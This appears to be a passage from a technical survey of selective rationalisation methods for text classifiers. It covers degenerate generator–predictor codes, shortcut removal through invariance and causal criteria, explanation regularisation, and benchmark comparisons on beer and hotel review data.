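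For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average over the possible selections, so it changes linearly as the generator shifts probability from one selection to another. Refitting the predictor at every point gives the minimum of many such lines, which is a concave curve. Its lowest points are at its ends, and gradient descent can end at the wrong one.

### How strong the evidence is

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor fits meaningless text by removing the accuracy term from the generator's objective, so that the generator selected a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data for beer aroma, close to that of a model trained on whole reviews. The whole-review model scored only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on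 them had learned trivial patterns.

The 95% was probably due in large part to memorisation, because it did not carry over to validation data. The 58% may also understate how much information the fragments contain, because that model had never trained on fragments. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on a random 10% of the words in reviews labelled for appearance, and it scored 65.7% on evaluation data, compared with 87.6% for whole reviews. Liu and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a predictor will fit almost anything the generator gives it, which is how a code between the two can start, but it doesn't show that such a code works on new reviews.

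Yu and colleagues found a possible code in short reviews that covered only appearance. With a tight limit on how much text it could select, Lei and colleagues' method tended to select colour words. From one positive review it took "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Since most of these reviews mention a colour, the generator could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4% with the selected text and 82.3% with the full text. Some colours may actually go with better scores, so this is less clearly a code than the full stop was. It is also more worrying, because colour looks like a good reason for an appearance score.

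### Why accuracy does not certify a rationale

*FR* reports that the basic method reached 97.5% accuracy on hotel service with a rationale F1 of only 33.5. The model classified 195 of the 200 test reviews correctly, and it could not have done this by always guessing the same label, because the test set is split almost evenly between positive and negative. Yet annotators had marked only about a third of the words it selected. *FR*'s own method had a lower accuracy of 94.5% but a higher F1 of 44.8. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one with the worse rationales.

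The low F1 alone does not prove degeneration, because the annotations are incomplete and the model may have selected comments about other aspects that correlate with good service. Hu and Yu (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*. They first trained the generator to select or leave out a review's first word depending on the label, then trained it together with a predictor as usual. In one run on beer palate, the basic method reached 85.9% accuracy with an F1 of 0.2, so almost nothing it selected was about the palate.

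A code like this can work on new reviews, because the generator receives the full text and can detect a genuine opinion before it selects the meaningless word. Accuracy on held-out data, and even on data from another source, may therefore come from opinions that the generator detected correctly but the rationale doesn't show.

### Using the whole text in training

Most repairs add information from the full text during training, so that the predictor depends less on what the generator happens to select.

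Yu and colleagues add a second predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words left out. If it does well, the generator must have left out useful evidence, and pays a penalty of

max(*L*ₚ − *L*ᶜ + *h*, 0)

where *L*ₚ is the loss when predicting from the selected words, *L*ᶜ is the loss when predicting from the rest, and *h* is the gap that the developer wants between them. Say *h* is 0.3. With a first-word code, *L*ₚ might be 0.05 and *L*ᶜ 0.10, because the real opinions are still in the leftover text, so the penalty is 0.25. If the generator selects those opinions instead, *L*ₚ might be 0.10 and *L*ᶜ 0.65, and the penalty is zero.

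Their strongest test of this idea gives the generator a label that another classifier has predicted from the full text. This should help the generator find relevant words, but it also makes it easier to encode the label in the selection. The results for beer appearance, with 10% of the words selected, were as follows.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Selected words that annotators marked (%) |
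|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Basic method with the second predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Generator given a predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Generator given a predicted label, with the second predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Supplying the label raised accuracy by five points but made the rationales much worse. The second predictor restored most of their quality but lowered accuracy by about one point. In reviews that cover several aspects, its penalty also has the side effect of discouraging the generator from leaving out comments about palate, because those comments help predict the smell score.

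A2R, a method from 2021, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each word weighted by a soft score from the generator. Training penalises the two predictors for disagreeing. This counteracts the concave loss that causes interlocking. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* points out that A2R is not guaranteed to avoid interlocking and that the developer has to tune the strength of the correction.

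*FR* takes a simpler approach, based on the observation that the predictor learns faster than the generator and so fits bad selections before the generator can improve. In the basic method, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's. *FR* avoids tuning the two rates by having both networks share an encoder, the part that turns words into vectors, so that only their final layers are separate. Because the encoder also processes the whole text for the generator, it is less likely to specialise in a code.

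The paper also proves that, if training reaches the best possible solution, the shared encoder gives the same representation to any two rationales made only of uninformative words. The predictor then cannot distinguish them, so a code built from them is useless. In practice, training may never reach that solution.

Hu and Yu's method, G-RAT, trains a separate guidance network on the full text. This network scores how much each word contributes to the prediction, and these scores, with some random noise added, steer the generator towards useful words. Later in training, a second loss term pulls the predictor's output towards the guidance network's. The guidance network is discarded after training, so the final classifier predicts from the selected words alone.

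The test with a misleading generator shows the limits of these repairs. The results below are for beer palate, and the first column shows how often the first-word code matched the labels before joint training.

| Initial code accuracy (%) | Basic: accuracy (%) | Basic: F1 | FR: accuracy (%) | FR: F1 | G-RAT: accuracy (%) | G-RAT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.2 | 59.1 | 0.2 | 73.3 | 26.5 | 82.2 | 62.1 |
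| 60.6 | 85.9 | 0.2 | 67.5 | 0.2 | 87.5 | 61.5 |
| 65.6 | 83.7 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 0.3 | 83.7 | 59.6 |
| 70.1 | 84.0 | 0.2 | 86.9 | 0.4 | 83.9 | 50.4 |
| 75.2 | 80.8 | 0.2 | 83.7 | 0.2 | 82.6 | 1.1 |

FR failed once the initial code was correct about 60% of the time, and G-RAT failed at 75%. *FR* had reported a much better result in a milder version of the test, with an F1 of 51.0 at 75%. Hu and Yu kept the sparsity and continuity penalties on while training the misleading generator, which they consider closer to real training. The starting point is still artificial. With ordinary starting weights, the two methods perform similarly. G-RAT's F1 was higher on appearance (84.0 against 82.8) and smell (76.6 against 73.4), and FR's was higher on palate (67.0 against 65.2).

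Another option is to train the two networks separately. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) does this with genetic search, which keeps and varies the best candidates instead of following a gradient. This removes interlocking, but a search that rewarded only accuracy could still find a code, because a good code allows accurate predictions.

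### Attacking the predictor's code

Liu and colleagues look for the code directly by adding a third network, the attacker, which selects text from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means positive, the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review by selecting a full stop. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will often fail because a negative review often contains none.

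Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker learns to select text that flips the predictor's labels. In the second, the generator and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to assign equal probability to both labels when given the attacker's selection. Selecting the full stop then no longer helps the predictor, so the generator has to select other text.

Mixed reviews could be a problem, since a negative review may contain genuine praise for the attacker to select. Suppose the generator selects a certain kind of praise from a share *P*₁ of the positive reviews, and the attacker selects it from a share *P*₂ of the negative ones. The predictor learns a target of 1 from the former and 0.5 from the latter, so its confidence that such praise is positive settles at

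(*P*₁ + 0.5*P*₂)/(*P*₁ + *P*₂)

If the two shares are equal, this is 0.75, so the predictor still gives the right label. If the praise is five times as common in the positive reviews, this rises to 0.92.

The table gives rationale F1 with about 10% of the words selected.

| Task | Basic | Basic with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
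| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The 9-point gain in F1 on beer appearance is larger than it looks. Annotators marked 18.5% of the text, so a model that selects about 10% would score only a little over 70 even if every word it selected were right. On hotel service, F1 rose by almost 14 points while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, another sign that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model selects text.

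All these results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of settings makes up for this, and the attacker improved the basic method in all twelve. This consistency is unlikely to be chance, but the size of each gain remains uncertain, and a difference of 0.2 points, as on hotel location with FR, is too small to be meaningful.

The beer scores also come almost entirely from positive reviews. Of the 936 reviews with annotations for appearance, 923 are positive. A generator that selected real praise from positive reviews but only a comma from negative ones would still get a high F1.

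A developer can check the predictor without annotations by measuring how often the attacker flips its label. The attacker did so most of the time against the basic method and around 50% of the time against a predictor trained to resist it. A high rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the predictor uses a meaningless code, because the attacker may have selected real opinions that support the opposite label. The developer would have to read the selected text to find out.

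### Why pretrained models can make it worse

Most of these experiments used GRUs, small networks that read one token at a time. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrained models such as BERT select worse rationales than GRUs, even though they represent language better. The F1 scores for beer aroma were as follows.

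| Method | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

Every method did better with a deeper GRU and worse with BERT. The reviews came from the original beer data, in which the aspects are strongly correlated, so some of the errors are probably comments on other aspects rather than codes.

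Yuan and colleagues also counted nearly meaningless rationales. A rationale qualified if the prediction was correct, it contained at most 20% of the annotated words, and at least a set share of it was punctuation and function words such as "of" and "the". With that minimum at 30%, BERT produced such rationales for 47.7% of test reviews, but ordinary English phrases can easily contain that proportion of function words. With a minimum of 50%, the figure was 12.4%. BERT's rate was well above the GRU's.

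Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to the way BERT's 12 layers mix information between tokens, which leaves the tokens' vectors very similar by the last layer. They summed the variance of the vectors across the tokens of a sentence and found that it was far lower in the final layer than in earlier ones. A generator working from the final layer therefore has difficulty distinguishing "caramel" from "the", while the predictor is powerful enough to fit whatever the generator selects.

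The PLMR method splits the pretrained model in two. The first seven layers of BERT, where the token vectors are still distinct, act as the generator, and the remaining five act as the predictor. The last two generator layers remove irrelevant tokens in stages. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and an extra loss term encourages it to predict at least as well from the rationale as from the full text.

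With 10% of the words selected, PLMR raised BERT's F1 on aroma from 32.0 to 64.0. It still reached 59.5 without the extra term, so most of the gain came from the changes to the generator. PLMR also beat the best GRU methods, scoring 89.0 on appearance at about 20% sparsity, compared with 82.6 for G-RAT. Larger pretrained models with 24 layers scored between 88 and 90, so size does not seem to make the failure inevitable.

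A developer who splits a model like this needs to check what passes between the two halves. Yuan and colleagues define the predictor's input as the selected tokens of the original text, so unselected words cannot reach it. If the predictor received those tokens' vectors from the seventh layer instead, unselected words could still affect the prediction, because the vectors would already contain information from the rest of the review.

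## Keeping a dataset's shortcuts out of the selected text

The full-stop code that Liu and colleagues found arose during training, but many datasets already contain spurious correlations, and methods that only prevent codes do little about those. For example, palate comments help predict a smell score, so the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion rewards a generator for selecting them.

### Why the MMI criterion cannot tell the passages apart

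In Chang and colleagues' probability model of a beer review, the smell passage, the palate passage and the overall verdict each predict the smell label correctly 90% of the time. The smell passage influences the label, and the label influences the overall verdict. The palate passage has no direct link to the label, but it matches the other two passages when they agree and is random when they disagree. Maximum mutual information (MMI) measures only predictive power, so it can't distinguish between the three passages.

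A better measure of predictive power would not help. Swapping the smell passage and the overall verdict in this model leaves every probability the same, so no one can tell from this one distribution's data alone which of the two determines the label.

Chang and colleagues solve this by adding a second environment, in which 60% of reviews have favourable smell comments instead of 50%. Nothing else in the model changes. Of 1,000 reviews in the new environment, 580 have a positive label (540 of the 600 with favourable smell comments and 40 of the other 400). The overall verdict is favourable in 522 (90%) of these 580 reviews and in 42 (10%) of the other 420. A favourable verdict is therefore right in 522 of the 564 reviews that have one, or 92.6%. The table shows how often each passage is right in the two environments.

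| Passage | First environment, favourable (%) | First environment, unfavourable (%) | Second environment, favourable (%) | Second environment, unfavourable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Overall verdict | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 86.7 |
| Palate | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 88.3 |

Only the smell passage has the same relation to the label in both, which makes it possible to identify.

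### Comparing environments

Chang and colleagues turn this into a training method called invariant rationalisation (INVRAT). It keeps the MMI criterion but adds the constraint that, given the selected text, knowing the environment must not help to predict the label.

The method uses three networks. A generator selects text, one predictor receives only that text, and a second predictor also receives the environment. The generator minimises

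*L*ᵢ + λ · max(*L*ᵢ − *L*ₑ, 0)

where *L*ᵢ is the loss of the first predictor, *L*ₑ is the loss of the second, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the generator selects the overall verdict, the second predictor can learn that a favourable verdict is slightly more reliable in the second environment. Its loss is then lower than the first predictor's, and the generator pays for the difference. If the generator selects the smell passage, the environment is no help and there is no penalty.

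The penalty can be very small. With equal numbers of reviews from the two environments in the example, selecting the overall verdict gives a gap of about 0.001 in a loss of about 0.32. Training noise could easily hide that gap, so in practice the environments need to differ more than these two do.

Chang and colleagues also prove that the smell passage is the safest choice when the test environment is unknown. They imagine an opponent who can change how often each kind of comment appears and how the other passages relate to the label, but not how the smell passage determines it. A predictor trained on the smell passage in the first environment has a loss of 0.33 whatever the opponent does. If the predictor uses the overall verdict instead, the opponent can reverse the verdict's link to the label so that it is right only 10% of the time, which raises the loss to 2.08. The proof assumes enough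 data, powerful enough networks and training that finds the best solution.

To test INVRAT, Chang and colleagues split 25,000 IMDB film reviews at random into two environments and added a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence. The choice of mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the two halves of the test data it agreed 10% and 30% of the time, so the link was reversed. The basic method selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while INVRAT never selected it and reached 87.1%.

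This is good evidence that INVRAT can remove a shortcut and improve out-of-distribution accuracy, though the conditions were favourable. The researchers had created the shortcut, so they knew its strength differed between the two environments. They also chose the training settings using validation reviews in which the punctuation was unrelated to the label. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't easily produce such data.

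For beer reviews, they had to construct the environments. They used a simple regression to predict each review's rating for the target aspect from its ratings for the other aspects. The quarter of reviews with the smallest prediction errors became one environment and the next quarter became the other, so the aspect ratings were strongly correlated in both. The table shows each method's rationale F1 when it selected 20 words. One of these methods, from Yu and colleagues, adds a second predictor for the unselected text.

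| Aspect | Basic | With predictor for unselected text | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

Chang and colleagues also showed people only the selected text and asked which aspect it was about. People guessed correctly most often with INVRAT's selections.

The main difficulty is finding suitable environments. The beer experiment needed ratings for every aspect, and someone had to suspect that the other aspects were the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* that dividing the data requires such prior knowledge, and that a division designed for known shortcuts can miss unknown ones. The general approach, invariant risk minimisation, also applies to classifiers that don't select text.

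### Adjusting for a common cause

Liu and colleagues give another small model of the beer data, in which the correlation comes from a common cause. Half the beers come from a good brand. Palate comments and smell comments are each favourable 90% of the time for good brands and 10% of the time for other brands. The smell label agrees with the smell comments 90% of the time. So 75.6% of reviews with favourable palate comments have a positive smell label, although palate has no effect on the label.

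A developer who knew the brands could remove this link with a standard technique called backdoor adjustment:

P(label | do(palate)) = Σ P(label | palate, brand) · P(brand)

The "do" means that someone sets the palate comments instead of observing them. Whatever the palate comments are, 82% of smell labels are positive for good brands and 18% for the others. Nine in ten favourable palate comments come from good brands, so the observed rate is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18% = 75.6%. The adjustment instead weights the two kinds of brand by their share of all beers, which gives 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 18% = 50%, so the palate comments no longer help predict the smell label.

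*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this technique to selective rationalisation in a method called Inter_RAT. Its main example is predicting the charge in a criminal case. A defendant punches a man in a fight and tries to resuscitate him, but the man later dies in hospital. The correct charge is manslaughter. But intentional homicide is more common in the data and often appears with words about violence and death, so a model may select those words and ignore the ones that show negligence.

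The adjustment requires the values of the common cause, which datasets rarely record. Yue and colleagues use the set of labels as a partial substitute and adjust the generator's selection for it. This makes some sense for criminal charges, since each charge has its own typical vocabulary, but less for a smell classifier, whose labels, "positive" and "negative", contain no direct information about the brand. Yue and colleagues also adjust the predictor, because they find that limiting the amount of selected text can itself create a spurious correlation between that text and the label.

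### Looking for necessary and sufficient words

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that Joshi and colleagues used to distinguish kinds of shortcut can also guide the selection of text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, introduce a method called causal rationalisation (CR), which favours words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. For each selected token *j*, they estimate a lower bound on the probability that the label would be *y* with the token and something else without it:

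score(*j*) = max(0, P(*y* | selection) − P(*y* | selection without *j*))

Suppose the selection is "smells of wet cardboard" and the predictor gives a 0.95 probability of a negative label. Removing "cardboard" lowers the probability to 0.60, so that word scores 0.35. Removing "of" leaves the probability at 0.95, so "of" scores zero. Training rewards the generator for selections whose words have high scores.

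This approach has a weakness, because both probabilities come from the predictor. If the predictor has learned that a comma at the start of a review signals a positive label, removing it lowers that label's probability, so the comma gets a high score. The score therefore measures whether the predictor relies on a word, which is closer to faithfulness than to whether the word determines the label. Zhang and colleagues' theory avoids this problem by using the probabilities of the real labelling process and assuming that the text contains all the relevant information.

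Beer-Spurious, the dataset used to test CR, adds a comma or a full stop to the start of each training and validation review, with an 80% link to the label, and leaves the test reviews unchanged. All the methods used BERT and selected 10% of the tokens. The "marks selected" columns show the share of the added marks that each method selected in the validation data, and the other columns show results on the clean test data.

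| Method | Aroma: marks selected (%) | Aroma: accuracy (%) | Aroma: F1 | Palate: marks selected (%) | Palate: accuracy (%) | Palate: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97.4 | 79.0 | 18.4 | 55.7 | 72.0 | 18.6 |
| FR | 41.2 | 84.5 | 27.0 | 11.6 | 76.2 | 21.7 |
| INVRAT | 40.3 | 84.0 | 27.9 | 7.2 | 76.5 | 22.5 |
| CR | 37.9 | 85.0 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 73.0 | 23.8 |

CR selected the fewest added marks for both aspects, but on aroma it still selected more than a third of them. FR, which has no mechanism aimed at shortcuts in the data, did almost as well. On palate, however, CR was less accurate than FR and INVRAT. The test sets have only 200 reviews each, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

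The comparison also put INVRAT at a disadvantage. The public version of the beer data rates each review on only one aspect, so Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the missing ratings to build environments the way Chang and colleagues had. Those environments were unrelated to punctuation, so the link between the added marks and the label was probably about equally strong in both. INVRAT would then have had no way to detect that link.

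FR's results depended heavily on the training settings. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that with a lower learning rate or half as much training, FR's F1 on Beer-Spurious rose to between 39.0 and 42.7 for aroma and between 29.3 and 34.7 for palate, all higher than CR's scores. Accuracy usually fell, to as low as 65.3% for aroma, but with half as much training FR scored higher than CR on palate in both F1 (32.6) and accuracy (76.3%). CR's advantage over FR in the main comparison may therefore be largely due to the choice of settings.

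CR also takes a lot of computation, because it has to run the predictor again for every token it tests. Zhang and colleagues tested only a random sample of tokens, with a sample size of 5% of the text's length, and removed beer reviews longer than 120 tokens from their data. They acknowledge that the method does not scale well to long texts.

### Checking what the unselected text adds

Liu and colleagues' 2023 method needs neither environments nor a record of the common cause. It relies on *d-separation*, a rule for reading independence from a causal diagram. In their model, the palate comments are connected to the smell label by the path

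palate comments ← brand → smell comments → label

Knowing the review's comments on smell blocks this path, so neither the palate comments nor the brand adds any further information about the label.

The method, called minimum conditional dependence (MCD), looks for a selection that makes the rest of the text redundant in this way. It minimises

*D*(P(*Y* | *X*) ‖ P(*Y* | *Z*))

where *X* is the whole text, *Z* is the selected text and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are the same. In practice, the predictor learns to classify from the whole text as well as from the selected text, and the generator learns to make the two predictions match.

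Liu and colleagues prove that the rest of the text is redundant exactly when the selection includes everything in the text that directly causes the label. The sparsity penalty then has to keep out unnecessary words. The proof assumes that the label does not affect any of the text. This assumption fails in Chang and colleagues' model, where the label affects the overall verdict, and in the natural language inference datasets in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses for a given label.

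Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, start from the same diagram but look at the text that remains after removing the selection. Let *C* be the causal text, *S* the spurious text and *N* irrelevant text. Because *C* blocks every path between the label and the rest,

P(*Y* | *C*, *S*, *N*) = P(*Y* | *C*, *S*) = P(*Y* | *C*, *N*) = P(*Y* | *C*)

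Removing *N* leaves *C* and *S*, which predict the label as well as the whole text does. Removing *S* leaves *C* and *N*, which also predict it equally well. Only removing *C* changes the prediction. The method, called maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), therefore trains the generator to maximise

*D*(P(*Y* | *X*) ‖ P(*Y* | *X* without *Z*))

The brand example shows how the three criteria differ. The numbers below are averages over all reviews, assuming the predictors have learned the exact probabilities.

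| Text selected | MMI: loss (lower is better) | MCD: divergence (lower is better) | MRD: divergence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comments | 0.325 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Palate comments | 0.556 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 |

In this example, the smell comments get the best score even under MMI. But a generator that starts with irrelevant text can lower its MMI loss by moving to either the smell comments or the palate comments, and it may get stuck on the palate comments. Under MRD, moving from irrelevant text to the palate comments does not lower the loss, so training should push the generator only towards the smell comments.

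Each value in the MCD column is the MMI value minus 0.325. The two always differ by a constant because the average divergence is the uncertainty about the label given the selected text minus the uncertainty given the whole text, and the uncertainty given the whole text doesn't depend on the selection. With exact probabilities, MCD and MMI therefore rank every possible selection in the same order, so any advantage of MCD must come from how it trains the networks. For example, its predictor also learns from the whole text, which seems to make it harder to mislead. In the test where the generator starts with a code that is right about 75% of the time, MCD's F1 was 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR.

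### Where maximum remaining discrepancy can fail

MRD treats the palate comments as irrelevant only while the smell comments remain unselected. Once the generator has selected the smell comments, the palate comments are the best remaining clue to the label, and selecting them too raises the divergence in the brand example from 0.231 to 0.368. A generator with room left under its sparsity limit will therefore add the shortcut to the rationale.

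A review that states the causal evidence twice creates a different problem. Suppose a reviewer writes "smells wonderful" at the start and "I love that aroma" at the end, and the predictor gives these probabilities of a positive label.

| Text removed | Probability of positive | Divergence from the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.95 | 0 |
| Either statement | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Both statements | 0.50 | 0.49 |

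Selecting only one statement barely improves the MRD objective, because the other still supports the prediction. The generator gets a useful signal only if it selects both. If the sparsity limit leaves room for just one, MRD scores a correct but incomplete rationale almost the same as irrelevant words. The derivation does not cover this case because it treats the causal text as a single block that the generator either removes or leaves.

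MMI has the opposite problem. One statement is enough to predict the label, so the generator gains a lot by selecting the first and almost nothing by adding the second. MRD's difficulty probably matters less over a whole dataset than in a single review, because reviews that mention the smell only once can still train the generator to select statements about it.

The results suggest MRD works reasonably well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained each method five times on the original beer data, where the aspects are strongly correlated, and on the hotel data. The table gives the average F1 with about 10% of the text selected.

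| Task | Basic | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer aroma | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

MRD's largest gain over MCD was 10.4 points, on palate. It also beat MCD in the other 17 combinations of dataset and sparsity, but by less than five points each time. On hotel cleanliness at 10%, NIR, which adds noise to the selected text during training, scored 37.6, higher than both. The basic method's average on aroma was low, with a standard deviation of 21.7, so it must have done well in some runs and very badly in others.

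On the beer data, MRD's advantage over MCD shrank to 0.1 points on appearance and palate and 0.8 on aroma when the methods selected 30% of the text. Annotators marked only 12% to 19% of the text in these reviews, so at 30% the generator can also select comments about other aspects after it has found the right ones, and MRD's objective rewards this. However, every method must select some unmarked text at that level, so the smaller advantage is only weak support for this explanation.

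Liu and colleagues report no classification accuracy for MRD. The predictor in their training procedure learns from the whole text and from the unselected text, but never from the rationale alone. A developer who wants a classifier that uses only the rationale therefore has to train another predictor on the rationales afterwards.

### Using marked examples or the size of a representation

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, look for shortcuts explicitly, using a small number of texts in which people have marked the rationale. They run an ordinary generator and predictor on these texts. If the prediction is correct but the generator selected words outside the human rationale, they treat those words as potential shortcuts and train the classifier not to rely on them.

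This method gives the classifier information that the labels alone can't provide, but it requires annotation. If annotators leave genuine evidence unmarked, as in the hotel data, the method would wrongly treat that evidence as a shortcut.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, address the incomplete rationales that MMI tends to produce. To measure the problem on beer aroma, they replaced part of the annotator-marked text with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the marked text was in place, restoring the rest lowered the predictor's loss only slowly.

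The N2R method uses the norm (length) of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected text. Training makes the encoder respond strongly to some patterns in its input, and text without those patterns tends to produce a short vector. The generator therefore learns to select text that makes the vector long, while the predictor learns to classify as usual. In the experiment with replaced words, the norm grew faster as the rationale became more complete, so it still rewarded the generator for finding the last part of the rationale.

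With about 15% of the text selected, N2R raised F1 from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance, from 65.8 to 68.7 on aroma, from 46.8 to 48.6 on hotel service and from 35.6 to 39.8 on cleanliness. Combining the norm with MMI gave slightly better results on all four. N2R also beat a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on both beer datasets, but Llama did better on hotel service (53.3) and about equally well on cleanliness (39.9).

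The norm doesn't protect against shortcuts, though, because it reflects which text the predictor has learned to use. If the predictor has learned to use palate comments, it should produce long vectors for them. Selecting more of the text the predictor uses can make a rationale more complete, but it can't make a spurious rationale causal.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

All these papers report results on BeerAdvocate, but their F1 scores are a poor basis for ranking the methods because even the basic method's score on beer appearance varies greatly between papers.

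| Method the paper introduced | Reviews used | Share of text selected | Network | F1 of the basic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVRAT | The half of the data with the most strongly correlated aspects | 10 words | GRU | 8.1 |
| CR | Cleaned data, up to 120 tokens per review | 10% | BERT | 20.0 |
| MCD | Original data | 10% | GRU | 23.6 |
| MRD | Original data | 11% | GRU | 60.0 |
| N2R | A different sample, with 33,782 training reviews | 15% | GRU | 66.5 |

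Some of the variation is easy to explain. INVRAT's training data had unusually strong correlations, and ten words are too few to cover what the annotators marked. Lei and colleagues created the "cleaned" data by removing many of the reviews with strongly correlated aspects, so it contains fewer shortcuts and is a weaker test of whether a method can avoid them.

The difference between the MCD and MRD papers is more worrying, because both used the original data and a similar amount of selected text. In the MCD paper, Liu and colleagues copied the 23.6 from Yue and colleagues, along with the scores for INVRAT (36.2) and Inter_RAT (54.6). Both methods look like large improvements over a basic score of 23.6.

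For the MRD paper, Liu and colleagues again copied the INVRAT and Inter_RAT scores but trained the basic method themselves, and it reached 60.0. The basic method beats both INVRAT and Inter_RAT in eight of the paper's nine combinations of beer aspect and sparsity. The more likely explanation is that the copied and new scores come from different training settings or different preparation of the data, not that the two methods for removing shortcuts usually make the rationales worse.

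A later experiment gives some support to the less favourable reading of Inter_RAT. When Liu and colleagues trained it in 2025, it scored 51.4 on beer appearance, again well below the basic method's 66.5. However, they had tuned the basic method's settings but changed only the sparsity penalty in Inter_RAT's original settings. They also describe Inter_RAT's training as very unstable.

The comparisons that use BERT have a similar problem. MRD scored 15.6 points higher than CR on beer appearance (54.6 against 39.0), but the two methods were used on different reviews. The CR score comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the cleaned, short reviews, while Liu and colleagues state that they used the original data for MRD. A developer choosing between these methods should train them on the same data and put equal effort into tuning each, including the basic method.

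A higher F1 would still not show that a method generalises better. Only two of the experiments described here measure accuracy after researchers removed or reversed a shortcut. One uses film reviews and the other is Beer-Spurious, and in both the shortcut is punctuation that the researchers added.

Chang and colleagues' beer experiment is a milder test, with a natural shortcut. Its validation reviews come from the half of the data in which the aspects are least correlated, so palate comments are less useful for predicting smell. With 20 words selected for appearance, INVRAT's accuracy on these reviews was 81.3% and that of Yu and colleagues' method was 82.6%, even though INVRAT's F1 was 39 points higher. Yu and colleagues' method was more accurate in six of the nine combinations of aspect and length, INVRAT was more accurate in two, and they tied in one.

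## Training with human rationales and edited examples

Anyone who reads a review can tell whether the comments on smell or those on palate determine its smell score, but the dataset's labels may not show this. Developers can bring this knowledge into training by marking the words the model should rely on, or by editing the texts so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Penalising the wrong explanation

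Explanation regularisation adds a term to the training loss that depends on the model's explanation of each prediction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, minimise

*L* = prediction error + λ Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ · *g*ᵢⱼ)²

along with the usual penalty on large weights. *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature *j* of example *i* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. *g*ᵢⱼ is the gradient of the labels' summed log probabilities with respect to that feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

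Suppose a review contains "Spielberg's wonderful film" and someone marks "Spielberg" as irrelevant. If the gradient is 0.8 for "Spielberg" and 0.6 for "wonderful", the penalty is λ × 0.8², or 0.64λ. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the prediction less sensitive to "Spielberg". Ross and colleagues do not reward large gradients on relevant words, because these gradients should be small when the model is confident.

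Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised it to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. They also used a text dataset, but not to remove a known shortcut.

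The penalty weight λ is hard to choose because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so picking the value with the highest validation accuracy can make the penalty too weak. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large.

Later methods for text usually compare all the model's token scores with a human rationale:

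*L* = prediction error + λ · (1/*n*) Σ |*r̂*ₜ − *r*ₜ|

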